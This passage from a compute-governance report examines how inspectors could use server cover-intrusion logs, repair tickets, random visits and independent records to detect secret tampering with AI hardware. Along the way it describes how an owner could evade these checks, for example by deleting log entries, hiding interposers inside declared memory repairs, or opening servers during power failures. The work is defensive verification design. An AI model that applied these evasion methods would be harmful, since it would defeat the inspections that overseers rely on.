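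*DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a much smaller system of 128 second-hand GPUs, which had 58 incidents in a year. Eight of the incidents, or 14 percent, were hardware failures that required a new part. Applying that share to Lablup's rate gives about 200 replacements a month, which agrees with the bottom of IBM's range. This is only a rough check because the two systems are so different.

The number of openings also depends on the owner's repair policy. *TENT* (2026) reports 382 failures in one month at a financial technology company. Over 70 percent involved GPUs, and these usually meant replacing the whole server. The largest group was GPU memory errors, which Lablup's system could sometimes correct automatically. An inspector therefore cannot treat another company's repair rate as normal, and an owner who wants more opportunities to open servers can adopt a policy of replacing parts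 early.

These rates also make sealed enclosures difficult. If each of the 18 compute trays in a rack failed at IBM's average rate of 2 percent a month, the rack would have about a 1 percent chance of getting through a year without a failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside the enclosure so that it can keep working after a few fail.

The log contains false alarms as well as repairs. One false alarm per server every five years adds about 167 entries a month in a fleet of this size. In total, the inspector would have to explain roughly 370 to 670 intrusion entries every month, which is too many to investigate one by one but easy for a computer to sort.

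### Matching openings to repair tickets

A genuine repair creates records before anyone touches the cover. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes the usual sequence in a large data centre. Monitoring software detects a problem and takes the machine out of service, and tests determine whether it is healthy. The system then identifies the faulty part and chooses an action for the technician, based partly on what others have already tried.

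The owner normally records the reason for opening a server in a repair ticket. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that each ticket at ByteDance lists the affected GPU, the fault type and time and, when available, the time the ticket closed. Hardware faults accounted for 41 percent of the tickets and software faults for 46 percent. A ticket for a software fault is normally a poor explanation for an open cover.

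An inspector could match openings to tickets like this:

1. Before each repair, the owner sends the inspector a ticket with the server's identity, the fault, the part concerned and the planned time.
2. The inspector's software pairs each intrusion entry with a ticket for the same server, and checks that the opening falls between the ticket's start and end.
3. It looks for signs of the fault in earlier monitoring data. The replacement of a memory module, for example, should follow memory errors.
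4. It compares the serial numbers of the server's components before and after the repair.
5. It lists openings without tickets and tickets without openings, and the inspector investigates both.

Suppose a ticket reports a failing memory module at 09:10 and closes at 13:00. The log shows the cover off from 10:22 to 10:41, and one module then has a new serial number. These records agree. If the same log shows the cover off again at 02:15 the next morning, with no ticket, the inspector has reason to ask why the server was opened.

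Repair tickets with no matching opening in the log reveal faulty sensors. If 400 repairs in a month required technicians to remove the cover and only 380 produced an entry, the sensors missed 5 percent of ordinary openings. The inspector can use this measured miss rate instead of the assumed one. That rate applies only to openings the owner was willing to declare, since an owner who deletes entries would leave the ones for genuine repairs alone.

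Comparing serial numbers does not help when the technician replaces nothing. A common remedy for a faulty card is reseating it, or taking it out and putting it back. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), an account of a large cloud company's network cards, reports that reseating resolved 63 percent of cases in one group and 39 percent in another. If the card is under the cover, the inspector sees a record of the cover being opened, followed by the same serial numbers as before. Someone who fitted an interposer under an existing memory module could leave the same pattern.

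Honest records also contain contradictions. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) traced GPUs through more than 14,000 positions, using serial numbers and logs of installations, failures and removals. It had to resolve records in which two GPUs seemed to occupy one position, and some GPUs had moved elsewhere as replacements. If 5 percent of 420 repairs a month had a missing or incorrect ticket, 21 openings would have no matching ticket. With the false alarms, the inspector would have about 190 unexplained events a month.

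Frequent repairs to the same server are not suspicious in themselves, because some servers are much less reliable than others. At Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times staff kept a server out of large jobs. But an owner who wanted to get inside a server could choose one with a bad history, where another repair would look normal.

Tampering during a declared repair is the hardest case, because every record may match the declared repair. The average repair in *TENT* took 160 minutes, while someone can install a DDRop board in minutes. Petrie and Aarne recommend controlled maintenance procedures so that a repair cannot disguise tampering. IBM's experience suggests applying them to memory repairs first. The supplier handled most failures of GPU boards and the links between GPUs, but IBM's own staff could replace memory modules. Memory repairs therefore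 give the owner's employees a good reason to work at the slots where an interposer would go.

The inspector could examine the slots after a random share of memory repairs, before the technician replaces the cover. Checking one repair in ten would give at most a 10 percent chance of catching a given interposer, but an owner who installed interposers during 20 repairs would have about an 88 percent chance of being caught, assuming each check was reliable.

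### Random visits

Random inspection can find opened servers even if the log is false. Suppose the owner has secretly opened 50 of 10,000 servers, and the inspector checks 200 chosen at random. Each check has a 0.5 percent chance of picking an opened server. The chance of missing all 50 is about 0.995 to the 200th power, or 37 percent, so the inspector finds at least one about 63 percent of the time.

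That assumes the check always recognises an opened server. The earlier sections give reasons to doubt this, especially for seals. The second column of results below assumes the check succeeds only 30 percent of the time.

| Servers secretly opened | Chance of finding at least one in 200, with a perfect check | With a check that works 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 6% |
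| 50 | 63% | 26% |
| 200 | 98% | 70% |

Repeated visits help a lot against widespread tampering. Four visits a year, each with a new random sample and a perfect check, would raise the chance of detecting tampering from 63 to 98 percent if 50 servers had been opened, but only from 2 to 8 percent if one had. These figures also assume that the traces last. If the owner fits an interposer, extracts a key and then removes it, a later inspector may find nothing unusual in the slot.

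In a good check, an inspector would identify the machine, examine its seals, open the cover, and compare the inside with photographs of the approved state. At half an hour per server, 200 checks take 100 hours, or about two and a half working days for a team of five. The log should record the inspector opening the cover within seconds, so the check also tests the sensor.

The inspector has to choose the servers after arriving, or the owner will have time to prepare them. Some may be unavailable because of repairs, but Petrie and Aarne expect a company that has tampered with a few devices to report them as "lost" or otherwise unavailable. The inspector could set a limit in advance on how many servers can be missing, based on the normal repair rate, and insist on seeing every missing server later.

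Logs can make these visits more productive. In the earlier example, where 100 of 10,000 servers were secretly opened, a random sample of 200 would contain about two of them. If the owner had not falsified the logs, 200 servers chosen from those with unexplained entries would contain about 17. But an owner who can delete entries will delete the ones that show which servers were opened, so part of every sample has to remain random.

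### Records that could contradict a false log

An owner who removes an intrusion entry may forget that other equipment recorded the same event. Petrie and Aarne likewise point out that when measurements of AI chips come from several independent sources, an attacker has to falsify all of them. In a data centre, however, the owner controls most of the sources.

| Record | What it could reveal | Who normally controls it | Main weakness |
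|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply to the server | An unplugged server with no declared repair | Owner | Power also fails for innocent reasons |
| Component serial numbers | Missing or substituted parts | Owner collects them; manufacturers have their own lists | An interposer need not change any of them |
| Chip attestation | A different chip or unapproved firmware | Manufacturer issues the keys; owner passes on the messages | An attacker may have extracted a key |
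| Cameras | Someone working at the rack without a ticket | Owner, unless the inspector installs them | A technician's body may hide the work |
| Rack-door sensors | Access to the rack when no server logged an opening | Owner | They do not show which server someone touched |
| Seals | A cover that has moved since the last visit | Inspector, though the owner has the sealed server | A skilled person can restore or copy them |
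| Manufacturer's service records | An undeclared repair, or a declared part that nobody supplied | Manufacturer | The owner may use parts from its own stock |

Suppose a server's log shows no chassis openings on 3 November. The rack-door sensor shows the door open from 14:02 to 14:31, and the power records show the server unplugged from 14:05 to 14:24, but there is no repair ticket. Neither the open door nor the power loss would mean much alone, but together they suggest that someone worked on the server for about 20 minutes. The inspector can then ask for the camera footage from that time.

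Power records are particularly useful for rack-scale systems, where pulling out a tray probably cuts its power. But innocent power faults are common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on training an AI model, describes several power events that made the entire fleet unusable, as well as individual servers that crashed without warning, mostly because of power faults. During a wider failure, an owner could open many servers while every power record showed the same innocent cause. After power returned, only latches, cameras or seals could show which servers someone had opened.

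At a larger scale, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared chips by comparing a data centre's actual power use with the amount its declared chips should need. The same comparison could also reveal the removal of many declared chips, or the presence of non-working replicas like those in the Supermicro-linked case. It could not reveal the opening of one server in 10,000, because that would change the total by at most 0.01 percent.

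Serial numbers and attestation are better evidence of what is in the server than of whether it stayed closed. If the same GPU signs a fresh message in January and again in July, the inspector has good evidence that the chip is still in use somewhere. But the chip could have spent March in another building, or someone could have added an interposer to its server.

Records the owner controls still have some value. Different teams often run the servers, the cameras and the door locks, so several people may have to cooperate to keep a false story consistent. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to limit cheating to a few trusted employees because of the risk of whistleblowers, but they note that dozens of employees took part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They think a state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret operation. Internal records are therefore a reasonable check on a company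 but a much weaker one on a government.

The inspector should receive copies before the owner knows which records will matter. Daily copies of tickets, door events and power readings would be small. Video is too large to copy in full, but the owner could send a hash of each hour's footage and keep the original. If the inspector later asked for the hour around 14:05 on 3 November, the hash would show whether anyone had edited the footage after the hash was made. The hash would not help if someone had covered the camera or fed it false pictures during recording.

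Records from parties with no stake in the result are the most valuable. A manufacturer that replaces most failed GPU boards has records of which servers its technicians visited and which parts they used. An inspector could check the owner's tickets against those records without asking the owner. The manufacturer may not want to upset a large customer, but to cover for the owner it would have to take part in the deception, which is riskier than ignoring it.

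### A cheap first layer, or false assurance

Ordinary intrusion sensors are practical to use now because many servers already have them, and collecting their logs requires little more than software. The alternatives will take time. Ansari cites an estimate that governance mechanisms inside AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, inspectors can use cover logs to date events that they would otherwise discover months later, if at all.

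Supporters can also argue that a safeguard need not be perfect to be useful. Ansari recommends following the model of nuclear inspections, where tampering should leave evidence that someone can later detect. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and greatly fear discovery from those who will spend heavily to cheat in secret and those who do not mind being caught. An ordinary sensor is a sensible measure against the first group and against a lone technician.

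The objection is that people will trust the record more than they should. Ansari warns that governance proposals that ignore adversaries can create "a false sense of security" and delay better alternatives. This warning applies well to cover switches, though it isn't specifically about them. They produce a reassuring green indicator that an official can put in a report, but the owner controls the indicator.

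In the probability example, an inspector who assumes that the owner cannot falsify logs will put the risk for a server with a clean log at 0.06 percent. If the owner can falsify them freely, the true figure is 1.1 percent, about 20 times as high. This mistake does the most harm if it leads the inspector to make fewer visits. Reducing the random sample from 200 servers to 50 would lower the chance of finding at least one of 50 opened servers from 63 to 22 percent, leaving the inspector worse off than with no sensors.

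Sensors could also burden honest owners more than dishonest ones. An honest company with ordinary switches would have to explain hundreds of false alarms and repairs, while a dishonest one could submit records that showed fewer. If every false alarm led to a penalty, owners would have good reason to disconnect the switches.

The objection is a convincing reason not to treat an unprotected clean log as proof, but the logs are still worth checking because an unexplained opening is informative. The safer policy is to add a server to the inspection list if its log shows an unexplained opening, but never to remove one because its log is clean. Only a record that the owner could not alter, such as a signed count of openings from a separate root of trust, should justify fewer visits.

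The claim that sensors are available now is also weakest for the servers that matter most. Recent NVIDIA and Meta compute trays probably have no cover switch, so there may be no existing sensor to enable as a cheap first layer. If someone has to add a switch anyway, one that has a latch and is wired to a root of trust would cost little more than one wired to the BMC.
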